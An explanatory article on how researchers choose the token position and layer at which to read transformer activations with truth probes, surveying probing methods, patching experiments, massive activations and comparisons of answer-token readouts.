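# Choosing where to probe a transformer for truth

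## What a truth probe reads inside a transformer

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether a piece of text is true. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes its input text to produce the next word. Researchers train truth probes because language models often produce false text, and the text alone does not show whether the model lacked the right answer or had it and produced something else. Researchers probed models for other properties before they probed for truth. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that tested whether a layer's activations contain syntactic categories, semantic roles or the length of a sentence. They add that researchers still have to think carefully about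 what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

A truth probe usually reads only one of the many thousands of vectors in a model. Whoever builds the probe has to choose which token's activations to read (the readout position) and which layer and component to read them from (the activation site). Most of the evidence on how to choose comes from open models of about 1 to 70 billion parameters, because probing requires access to activations. This evidence may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

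### From a sentence to a grid of vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A typical tokenizer splits the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." into eight tokens: "The", "city", "of", "Paris", "is", "in", "France" and the full stop. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) probes two models that use 4,096 numbers per token. At first, each vector encodes only which token it stands for and, in some models, the token's position in the sequence.

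The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in those two models. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", a small feed-forward network). The attention block consists of several heads that work side by side, and it is the only part of the layer that moves information between tokens. At "France", for instance, a head might pick up something from the vector at "Paris". The MLP block works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

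h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is the vector at one token after layer l. The attention block computes its output from h(l−1) at this token and earlier ones, and the MLP block computes its output from the sum of h(l−1) and the attention output. The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step. If one of the 4,096 coordinates is 0.2 before the layer, it becomes 0.6 when the attention block adds 0.5 and the MLP block subtracts 0.1.

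Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each block only adds to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of everything before it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this property to break the vector down into the outputs of the earlier blocks. A probe on the residual stream after layer 15 reads the initial vector plus the outputs of 15 attention blocks and 15 MLP blocks, while a probe on the MLP output of layer 15 reads only one term of that sum.

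Probes can also target individual attention heads, which are even finer sites. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) writes the attention output as a sum over heads. Each head projects the stream into a smaller space, combines information across tokens there, and projects the result back to full width. If the stream has 4,096 numbers and the layer has 32 heads, each head has 128 numbers. The paper places its probes in this smaller space, before the projection back.

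### Why the last token is the usual choice

Models that generate text from left to right apply a causal mask, so a head at one token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) states that heads at position i take input from every position j ≤ i, and the MLP takes input from position i alone.

The running example and "The city of Paris is in Peru." share their first six tokens, so their activations over those tokens are identical at every layer and in every head. No probe on "Paris", however well trained, can tell the true sentence from the false one. At "France", the model has processed the word that seems to decide whether the sentence is true, but the claim isn't complete until the full stop. "The city of Paris is in France's far south" starts with the same seven tokens and is false.

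The last token is the only position whose activations can depend on the entire text. Probing there is also convenient, because a researcher can do it on any dataset without first finding the decisive word in each example.

The vector at the full stop can depend on earlier tokens, but it doesn't have to. It starts as the embedding of a full stop, and any information about Paris must reach it through attention heads, which copy only some of what earlier vectors contain. A copy there isn't necessary, because later tokens can still attend directly to the vectors at "Paris" and "France". Training encourages a summary at the full stop only to the extent that it helps predict later tokens.

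Azaria and Mitchell argue that knowing whether a sentence is true helps a model predict the text that follows. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to go on to call this a misconception of the past, while after "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to turn to other planets. A model that predicts well should therefore represent the difference somewhere. This is a reason to expect a truth signal, but a weaker reason to expect it at one particular token, and the signal can appear before the last token. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) write in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that the model must also be capable of evaluating the truth of its input and must actively do so, and that it is unclear exactly when this holds.

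The argument from the causal mask also applies only to some models. Two of the six models that Burns and colleagues tested, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, are encoders, in which every token can draw on every other. The last token in these models has no more access to the input than any other token, so reading it is purely a convention.

### What the probe computes

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector x by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

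p(x) = σ(θ · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights θ form a direction in activation space, and b shifts the point at which the probe is undecided. Suppose the vector had only three numbers, x = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights θ = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.2. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding b gives 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.9, and σ(0.9) is about 0.71, so the probe gives the text a 71% probability of being true.

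The usual way of finding θ and b is logistic regression, which adjusts them until the probabilities fit the labels of a training set as well as possible. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, propose something simpler, the mass-mean probe. It requires no fitting by trial and error. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and takes the difference:

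θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Suppose two true statements have activations (3, 2) and (5, 2), and two false ones have (1, 0) and (1, 2). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so their difference is θ = (3, 1). Marks and Tegmark centre their data, which here means subtracting the overall mean (2.5, 1.5) from every point. A new statement at (3, 1) becomes (0.5, −0.5). Its score is the dot product with θ, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73.

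Marks and Tegmark point out a problem with logistic regression. Statements also differ in features other than truth, and the direction of such a feature may not be at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression then tilts θ to cancel the interference. The tilted probe can separate the training examples very well, but it no longer points along the truth direction. This tilt is useful when the test data resemble the training data, and for that case Marks and Tegmark multiply the mass-mean direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives less weight to noisy directions. In the toy example, both coordinates are equally noisy within the classes, so the correction would change only the length of θ.

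A probe can also be nonlinear. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Such a network can pick up more complicated patterns than a linear probe, but it does not give a single truth direction.

To compare sites, researchers need a measure of how well each probe performs. The obvious measure, accuracy, depends on where they set the cut-off between "true" and "false", but AUROC does not. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same probe labels four of the six statements correctly, an accuracy of 67%.

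Azaria and Mitchell's last-layer classifier was only 61.9% accurate at a cut-off of 0.5 on sentences generated by the model OPT-6.7B, yet its AUROC was 0.76. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cut-off, which averaged about 0.87, and accuracy on the rest rose to 70.5%.

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUROC of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. The method of Burns and colleagues can invert the ranking because it searches for a truth direction without labels, so nothing in the search determines which end of the direction means "true".

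### Three targets under one name

Studies of "truth" in language models train probes on at least three different things, and each suggests its own place to read.

Statement truth is whether a statement that the model reads is true. The label depends only on the sentence and the world, so it is the same for every model. Marks and Tegmark study only this target, and under their definition "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value because it is not a declarative statement. The natural position to probe is the end of the statement, where the claim is complete.

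When the label is answer correctness, it depends on what the model generated, so two models can receive different labels for the same question. There are also several sensible tokens to probe. A probe on the end-of-question token, the last token of the prompt, can only predict whether the coming answer will be right. A probe on the exact answer token reads the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut, while the last token of that reply may come several sentences later. Azaria and Mitchell give an example of an error that begins before the wrong answer appears. A model writes that Tiztoutine is a town in Africa "located in the republic of". The town is in Morocco, a kingdom, so the model can no longer finish the sentence correctly, and it writes "Niger".

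Honesty, or belief, concerns the relation between what a model outputs and what it represents internally. Burns and colleagues were after this when they tried to find what models know as distinct from what they say. Marks and Tegmark mention a model that is prompted for a wrong answer and outputs "Paris is in Egypt". The statement is false and the answer incorrect, but the model has followed its instructions and may well represent the right country internally. In the Tiztoutine case there may be no belief to contradict. Labels for this target are hard to get because nobody can look up what a model believes. A reading at the end of the reply risks mixing the model's estimate of the facts with the words it has just produced, which is a reason to read before the reply begins as well as inside it. The same risk is a reason for caution about the final layer, which Azaria and Mitchell describe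 as primarily focused on generating the next token.

### The size of the choice, and the first conventions

When a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer processes a text of 20 tokens, it produces 640 residual stream vectors (32 × 20), one per token after each layer. It also produces 640 attention outputs, 640 MLP outputs and 20,480 individual head outputs (32 × 32 × 20). A probe could read any of these 22,400 vectors. It could also combine vectors from several tokens, and 20 tokens form more than a million different subsets.

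A search over so many sites will turn up good scores by luck. If 22,400 probes gave random, independent answers on the same 100 test statements, the best would still get about 70 right. The effect is smaller in practice because real sites contain much of the same information, but a researcher who picks the best site and reports its score on the same data will overstate the probe's accuracy.

The founding studies cut the problem down by fixing the token in advance and searching, if at all, over layers or heads.

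| Study | Text the model processes | Readout position | Activation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | A question followed by a candidate answer | Last token | Last layer, by default |
| Azaria and Mitchell | A single statement, supplied or generated | Final word | Layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and the last, each with its own classifier |
| Li and colleagues | A question followed by a supplied answer | Last token | Every attention head in every layer, one probe each |
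| Marks and Tegmark | A single statement | Full stop | Residual stream at one layer, such as layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B |

These conventions differ more than they appear to. Most of the statements that Azaria and Mitchell print have no full stop, so the last token belongs to a content word such as "Aruba", whereas Marks and Tegmark probed at a punctuation mark with no content of its own. Burns and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used questions with answers taken from the datasets, so their probes classified answers that the model had read rather than generated. Of the four groups, only Marks and Tegmark chose their position by experiment. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes.

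Fixing the token and searching over layers is still common. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applies Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to the final token at six layers and reports the best result. *LUMOS* (2026) also reads the final token and selects the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out data.

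## Reading a statement: the last word or the full stop

A truth probe could read "The city of Paris is in France." at the last word or at the full stop. Azaria and Mitchell used the last word for most of their statements. Marks and Tegmark chose their position by running a patching experiment to find out which tokens a model relies on when it labels a statement true or false.

### Patching every token at every layer

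The experiment needs a task in which the model's output depends on whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark used a few-shot prompt, which shows the model solved examples before the one to be completed. The first line is "The city of Tokyo is in Japan. This statement is: TRUE". The second has the same form but puts Hanoi in Poland and ends in "FALSE". The third, "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", stops at the colon, so the model's next token is its answer. A second version of the prompt changes only "Chicago" to "Toronto", which makes the last statement true.

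The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and store the residual stream vector at every token after every layer.
2. Run the model on the Chicago prompt, but at one token and one layer replace the vector with the stored one. All later computation uses the replacement.
3. Record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next token.
4. Repeat for every other token and layer.

Suppose the unpatched Chicago prompt gives "TRUE" a probability of 0.2 and "FALSE" 0.7. The difference in log probabilities is then −1.25. If a patch changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the difference becomes 0.69, so replacing the vector has raised it by almost 2. A patch before the city name can't change anything, because the two prompts are identical up to that point. There are nine tokens from the city name to the colon (if the name is a single token), and LLaMA-2-13B has 40 layers, so about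 360 patches could matter.

Most of the large effects in LLaMA-2-13B came from three groups of vectors. The first lies over the city name and probably encodes which city it is. The second lies over the colon at the end of the prompt. When Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output layer directly to these vectors, the top candidates were tokens such as "true" and "TRUE", so these vectors already encode the model's answer. The third group lies between them, over "Canada" and the full stop. Because these vectors are at the end of the statement and influence the verdict, Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that they represent whether the statement is true.

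The patched prompt still contains "Chicago", and later tokens can attend to that word directly. Patching at the full stop still moves the output towards "TRUE", so the model apparently takes a good part of its verdict from the end of the statement. The experiment shows less about what the vectors contain, because a patch replaces the whole vector. The new one could carry a truth value or just the information that the city is Toronto, which a later layer would then compare with Canada. Marks and Tegmark narrowed this down in a separate experiment by shifting the vectors only along the probe direction.

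### Why Marks and Tegmark read the full stop

Marks and Tegmark used the most downstream vector in the group at the end of the statement for their probes. In LLaMA-2-13B, this is the vector at the full stop in layer 15. They had located the group using a few-shot prompt but dropped the prompt for probing, so the text gives no indication that truth matters. Only the probes' success without the prompt justifies using the same site.

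They compared the full stop with the last word using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. At the full stop, these directions separated true statements from false ones. At the last word, they sometimes captured the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or not. This is expected because the vector at "China" starts as the embedding of that word, whereas every full stop starts from the same embedding.

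The cluster did little harm in this dataset, because Marks and Tegmark drew the countries for the false statements in proportion to their frequency among the true ones. "China" was therefore no more common in true statements than in false ones. Without that step, the last word could help predict whether a statement was true. If a fifth of the true statements ended in "China" and the false countries came evenly from a list of 100, a statement ending in "China" would be true about 95% of the time (0.20 / 0.21). A probe at the last word could learn this pattern easily. A probe at the full stop could learn it too, since attention heads can copy the word's identity there, but that information would compete with whatever else they copy.

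The case for the full stop is weaker in LLaMA-2-70B, the largest of the three models. LLaMA-2-7B and 13B both store information about the whole statement at the closing punctuation. LLaMA-2-70B does so for the city statements but not for statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." The quotation mark before the full stop in the Spanish statements does not by itself explain the difference, because the two smaller models processed the same punctuation. Probes on LLaMA-2-70B still classified the Spanish statements well, with more than 95% accuracy even when trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". A probe can apparently read truth at the end of a statement even when patching does not show that the model stores a summary at the full stop.

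*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the convention in general. Reading the full stop works only if a signal that arises several tokens earlier lasts until the end, so the paper recommends reading the token that completes the claim, such as "US" in "Boston is in the US." The result for LLaMA-2-70B supports this objection. But the recommended method requires someone to find the right word in every statement, and the vector at that word is the one most likely to reflect the word's identity. The paper also finds that probes trained on the last token assign confident scores to words such as "the", "city" and "of", before the sentence has claimed anything. A high score from such a probe therefore means little unless it comes from the kind of token the probe was trained on.

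### Punctuation as a summary of the clause

The idea that models collect information at punctuation marks comes from research on sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) that information about a clause gathers at later tokens that have no sentiment of their own, such as commas, full stops and some nouns. They call this the summarization motif.

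The main test by Tigges and colleagues used short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the prompt ends with words such as "John feels very". The researchers measured how strongly the model Pythia-2.8B preferred "excited" to "nervous" as the next word, then patched in activations from a story where the characters had the opposite feelings about parties. They kept the attention patterns fixed so that the model could not stop attending to the patched tokens. Patching the whole phrase ("John hates parties,") reduced the preference by 75%. Patching only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and patching only the commas, which summarise those words, reduced it by 37%.

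The summary at the full stop became more important as the text after it grew longer. Tigges and colleagues ended the phrases with full stops, inserted irrelevant text after them, and divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio was 0.29 with no extra text, 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. If truth behaves like sentiment, a summary at the full stop matters more in a long document than in the short, isolated statements researchers usually use to train truth probes.

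The effect also appears in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contain a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62% when they removed the sentiment direction from every token, and to 82% when they removed it only from the commas. Removing random directions from every token changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

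These experiments concern sentiment in models of at most 2.8 billion parameters. They also show that a model can store a summary at a word as well as at punctuation. In one task, GPT-2 small stored the sentiment of a review at the word "movie". The direct evidence about truth comes from the patching experiment on the LLaMA-2 models.

Later work suggests that the role of punctuation varies a lot between models. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about short texts, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set activations to zero, one layer at a time. They counted punctuation as necessary in a layer if zeroing only the full stops and the question mark made accuracy collapse, and as sufficient if accuracy stayed high when they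 zeroed everything else. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of the DeepSeek model's 24, and none of Gemma's.

The count for GPT-2 probably overstates the case for full stops. In its late layers, the question mark alone was enough, but the question mark is the last token of the example prompt. If the model produces its answer from that token, the answer has to be there by then, whether or not punctuation matters elsewhere. A swap experiment by Chauhan and colleagues is more relevant to full stops. They copied the vector at the first full stop of one text into another text and asked about the first text. In the DeepSeek model, the copied vector produced the matching answer in about 60% of cases at layer 4 but only about 20% at other layers. The effect peaked at the same layer in GPT-2 and was very small in Gemma. Researchers who want to rely on a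 summary at the full stop should therefore test for it in the model they are using.

Two other papers are compatible with the idea but do not establish it. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that models do worse on a knowledge test and a long-text test when the input lacks its commas, articles and other minor words, but removing words also makes the text harder to read. *SepLLM* (2024) describes models trained so that each token can attend only to its neighbours, the first tokens and the separators. Such a model has to condense each segment into its separator, but an ordinary model does not have to.

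### Why a model would carry truth forward

A summary of sentiment helps a model continue a review, but the benefit of a summary of truth is less obvious. Azaria and Mitchell argued that truth helps to predict the following text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) turn a similar idea into a model small enough to analyse.

Ravfogel and colleagues start from the premise that false statements tend to occur together. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. As evidence, they use a corpus of news articles in which annotators marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events are marked as certainly false. The probability that two events from the same article are both marked this way is 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected if such events were spread at random.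 These labels are only a rough proxy for false statements, since an article can accurately report that an event did not happen.

Each training sequence for the small model has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

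Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are 100 possible attributes. A model that ignores the first pair can give the correct second attribute a probability of only 0.8 + 0.2/100 = 0.802. A model that checks the first pair does better. If y is correct, the correct y′ follows more than 99% of the time, and if y is wrong, all 100 attributes are equally likely. With a very large number of attributes, the average saving per prediction is

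H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is 0.72 bits for ρ = 0.8. It peaks at 1 bit for ρ = 0.5 and falls to 0.08 bits for ρ = 0.99. A model trained to predict the next token therefore has a reason to track truth even though no label in the data mentions it.

The network has one attention layer with a single head, followed by a normalisation step, and no MLP. In the simplest version, every subject and attribute has its own coordinates, and the head averages over the tokens so far. Training leads the head to transform a subject into its expected attribute minus the subject itself, and an attribute into its expected subject minus the attribute. With every coefficient set to 1, the contributions of the first pair add up as follows:

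- "France" then "Paris": (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0
- "France" then "Rome": (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome), where nothing cancels

The true pair leaves no terms, while the false pair leaves four, with a combined squared length of 4. The normalisation step then divides the vector by its length. If the rest of the vector has a squared length of 5, the total is 5 after a true pair and 9 after a false one. A component of size 1 that supports the correct second attribute becomes 1/√5 = 0.45 after a true pair and 1/3 = 0.33 after a false one, so the model predicts more confidently after a true statement.

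Normalisation also lets a linear probe read truth. Before this step, the leftover terms point in a different direction for each false pair and average to zero, so no single direction separates false from true. Afterwards, the components that all sequences share are larger in true sequences than in false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove both results for the output at y.

A fuller version with learned embeddings and attention, trained with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. A linear probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, so for a long stretch of training the network had learned the facts but did not yet represent truth linearly.

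Toy networks with more than one layer sometimes encoded truth at y, the last word of the first claim, and then copied it to x′, the first word of the next. In other runs on the same task, only x′ carried the signal, so a probe at y would have found nothing. The toy sequences have no full stop. In ordinary text, the full stop sits between y and x′, which makes it a plausible place for the signal, but the toy model does not predict that the signal will be there.

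Ravfogel and colleagues checked one consequence in LLaMA-3-8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. After two false sentences, the correct last word of a third was 4.55 times less likely than after two true ones. This fits the theory, but another mechanism might produce the same result, and Ravfogel and colleagues say theirs is probably one of several. In their setup, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject, so the theory gives no reason to expect a model to separate what is true from what people commonly write.

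### Finding the full stop in practice

A researcher who decides to read the full stop still has to check that the probe is reading it. Tokenizers turn frequent character sequences into single tokens, which can include a full stop joined to a closing quotation mark or a line break. The Spanish statements end in such a pair of characters, so depending on the tokenizer, their last token is either a plain full stop or a merged token with a different embedding. A statement that ends in a plain full stop on its own may also end in a merged token when a line break follows it in a prompt. A probe trained on one kind of token may do worse on the other. If the two kinds occur at different rates in true and false statements, the probe can learn to detect punctuation instead of truth. The simplest safeguard is to print the token at the readout position for every item in the dataset.

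Some texts, such as headlines, list items and answers cut off by a length limit, have no final punctuation. Their last token is a content word, so a dataset with both kinds of ending mixes two readout positions. Marks and Tegmark made the positions comparable by adding a full stop to the statements they took from an older dataset, CounterFact. They kept only complete sentences, which matters because a full stop after half a sentence creates a different claim.

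Chat software wraps each message in a template, with special tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's, so the last token of the input belongs to the template, not the statement. Counting back a fixed number of tokens doesn't solve this, because templates differ in length. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that the header before an assistant's reply takes up several tokens in Llama models, and warns that fixed offsets can distort comparisons between model families. It recommends anchoring positions to the template. For a statement, the researcher can find where its text ends and use the token there. The choice of punctuation mark may matter less, since *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) obtained very similar truth directions from prompts ending in a full stop and in a colon.

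### Unusually large activations at full stops

A few activations in language models are thousands of times larger than the rest, and some of them occur at full stops. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest is around 2,600 and the median is 0.2. Massive activations appear in a few fixed coordinates, usually emerge within a single early layer, and persist until the last few layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) identifies the MLP block as their main source.

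Their position depends on the model. The first two columns below are based on findings by Sun and colleagues, and the third applies those findings to a probe that reads a single sentence at its full stop.

| Models | Tokens with massive activations | Effect on the readout |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 | First token only | None expected |
| LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | First token, and the first full stop or line break | The probe reads an affected token |
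| LLaMA-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 | First token, delimiters, and some words such as "and" or "of" | Possible |

The best-known site, layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B, is therefore safe. In LLaMA-2-7B, however, massive activations appear at the first full stop. In the few-shot prompt, that full stop follows "Japan", so the one after "Canada" is unaffected. A bare statement has only one full stop, so the massive activations appear there. In this model, the patching experiment and the probes would therefore use full stops in quite different states.

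A massive activation at the full stop can interfere with the summary of the statement stored there. Each block normalises its input vector by dividing it by its root mean square, which a few huge values dominate. Sun and colleagues found four massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B, two at each affected token. Even if the full stop has the two smallest, 802 and 477, the root mean square over 4,096 coordinates is about 15. A typical coordinate of 0.2 then enters the next block as 0.014. Sun and colleagues also observed that the normalised vectors at affected tokens become extremely similar, and that these tokens pass on nearly the same values whatever the text is. Later tokens can therefore get little information about the statement from such a full stop.

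A probe on the residual stream reads the vector before normalisation, so it can still use the smaller coordinates, but the massive ones can distort it. The massive coordinates vary little relative to their own size but a lot relative to the other coordinates. The largest one in LLaMA-2-7B has a standard deviation of 141, while the ordinary coordinates that Sun and colleagues sampled have values of 0.3 to 0.6. If the value at the full stop varied as much, the means of 500 true and 500 false statements would typically differ by about 9 in that coordinate by chance. A mass-mean probe takes its direction from the difference between those means, so this noise could swamp the truth signal. The value probably varies less across short statements built from one template.

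Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean probes did worse than logistic regression on LLaMA-2-7B but not on the two larger models. Massive activations could be part of the reason, but LLaMA-2-70B can also have them at delimiters. Marks and Tegmark attribute the general improvement with size to more abstract representations in larger models, and their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

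The problem is easy to detect because the largest coordinate at the readout position will be much larger than the others. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance, or dropping the affected ones, stops them from distorting the probe, but it can't restore a summary that the model never stored there. A special token at the start of the text helps in some models. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B the massive activation moves from the first full stop to this token, whereas Sun and colleagues found that the token doesn't change where massive activations occur in LLaMA-2-7B.

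## Reading the model's own answer: before, during and after it

When a model replies "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and continues for several sentences, a probe can read the end-of-question token, the exact answer token or the last generated token. Orgad, Toker and colleagues compared these positions in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) and found that probes on the exact answer token usually predict best whether the answer is correct. The size of this advantage depends heavily on the task and on how the model phrases its replies.

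### What each position can contain

Because of the causal mask, the activations at the end-of-question token are the same whatever the model generates next. This matters when the model samples its answers, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities. Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral-7b-instruct 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" 29 times and gave the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once. All 30 answers follow the same end-of-question vector, so a probe there must give them all the same score.

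A probe that reads the model before it answers can at best estimate how often the model will succeed. Suppose a model answers the easy half of the questions correctly in 80% of samples and the hard half in 20%, and the probe predicts these rates exactly. A random correct answer comes from an easy question 80% of the time, and a random wrong answer comes from a hard one 80% of the time. If we pair a correct answer with a wrong one at random, the correct answer scores higher in 64% of pairs and ties in 32%. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.80, and no pre-answer probe can do better on these data.

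This ceiling disappears under greedy decoding, in which the model always generates its most probable next token, because the prompt then determines the whole answer. But a probe reads only one vector, and the vector at the end of the question directly determines only the first token of the reply, which may be "The". The model may not compute "Hartford" until several tokens later.

The vector at "Hartford" can reflect both the question and the answer, so a probe there can in principle detect whether the two match. Orgad and colleagues showed that such a probe can distinguish between different answers to the same question. They used an exact-answer probe to choose among 30 sampled replies. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question on which the model had no consistent preference for the correct answer, but barely changed where the model was already mostly right.

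The vector at the last generated token can depend on the entire reply, including any correction after "Hartford". But like the vector at the full stop of a statement, it need not contain a summary. If the reply ends with a remark about Hartford's insurance companies, the last vector may encode more about that remark than about the capital of Connecticut.

### Comparing the three positions

Orgad and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b on ten datasets. The tasks include answering trivia questions (TriviaQA), solving arithmetic word problems (Math) and judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB). The models replied freely, with greedy decoding, whereas many earlier studies had pushed the model to answer within a token or two. A linear probe predicted whether each reply was correct. The researchers used validation data to choose the best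 layer for each position.

They define exact answer tokens as those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what follows. To find them in practice, they used a procedure with several steps:

1. If the task has a fixed set of possible answers, simple rules locate the answer in the reply.
2. For open questions, a program searches the reply for the reference answer.
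3. If the reference answer isn't there, Mistral-7b-instruct receives the question and the reply, along with some solved examples, and copies out the short answer. The program accepts the result only if it occurs word for word in the reply, and makes up to five attempts.
4. The researchers discard questions for which every attempt fails.

When an answer spanned several tokens, probing the last one worked best. Probing the token right after the answer worked almost as well. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the average AUROC over the ten datasets was 0.87 at the last answer token and 0.86 at the next token. The table below shows individual results and averages over all ten. NLI is a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

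| Model | Dataset | End-of-question token | Last exact answer token | Last generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7b | NLI | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Average | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | Average | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7b | Average | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
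| Llama-3-8b | Average | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

On average, probing at the exact answer token beats probing at the last generated token by about 0.08 to 0.10. The gain is twice that for Mistral-7b-instruct on Math and nearly zero for Llama-3-8b-instruct on TriviaQA, possibly because the model works out an arithmetic result while it writes the reply, whereas a trivia question mostly tests whether it has stored a fact. The exact answer token is a good default, but on NLI the end-of-question token gives the best result for Mistral-7b.

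The results for the last token are also fragile. On Winobias, a test of which person a pronoun refers to, the probe on Mistral-7b scored 0.65 at the last generated token and 0.84 one token earlier. On IMDB, the last generated token has the same score and margin of error as the token after the answer, and the token before it has the same score and margin as the answer itself. The IMDB replies probably consist of a label and one closing token, which would put the last generated token right after the exact answer token.

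Orgad and colleagues also probed every token from the end of the question to the end of the reply. The signal was strong immediately after the prompt, weakened as the reply began, and peaked at the exact answer. It rose again towards the end of the reply but stayed below the peak. This pattern appeared in nearly all the datasets and models.

Focusing on the exact answer tokens also helps a simple detector that works without a probe. It takes the lowest logit (the model's raw score for a token) in the reply as a measure of confidence. Restricting it to the exact answer tokens raised its AUROC for Mistral-7b-instruct from 0.63 to 0.75 on TriviaQA and from 0.51 to 0.71 on Math. Most words in a long reply have little to do with whether the answer is right, so including them makes the measure less informative.

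The way answers are extracted could inflate the results for open questions. The program finds most correct answers by matching the reference, while Mistral-7b-instruct extracts the wrong ones. If the two methods tend to end answers on different kinds of token, for instance because Mistral includes a unit or a surname that the reference leaves out, the probe can learn to recognise the extraction method. Orgad and colleagues note that a model could extract every answer, and say they used matching for efficiency. Anyone who repeats the experiment can remove this risk by using one extractor throughout.

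### How much a probe can predict before the answer

A system that probes the end-of-question token can act on the score before it generates anything, for example by looking up a document or passing the question to a stronger model. It also doesn't need to extract the answer from the generated text. Orgad and colleagues list several earlier studies that probe this position, including *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024).

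How well a pre-answer probe works depends on why the model fails. The four models answered HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, both with and without the relevant Wikipedia passages. Without passages, the average AUROC over the models was 0.75 at the end-of-question token and 0.82 at the exact answer token. With passages, it fell to 0.58 and 0.76. A pre-answer probe can apparently detect whether a model has the facts it needs, but it is much worse at predicting whether the model will use a passage correctly.

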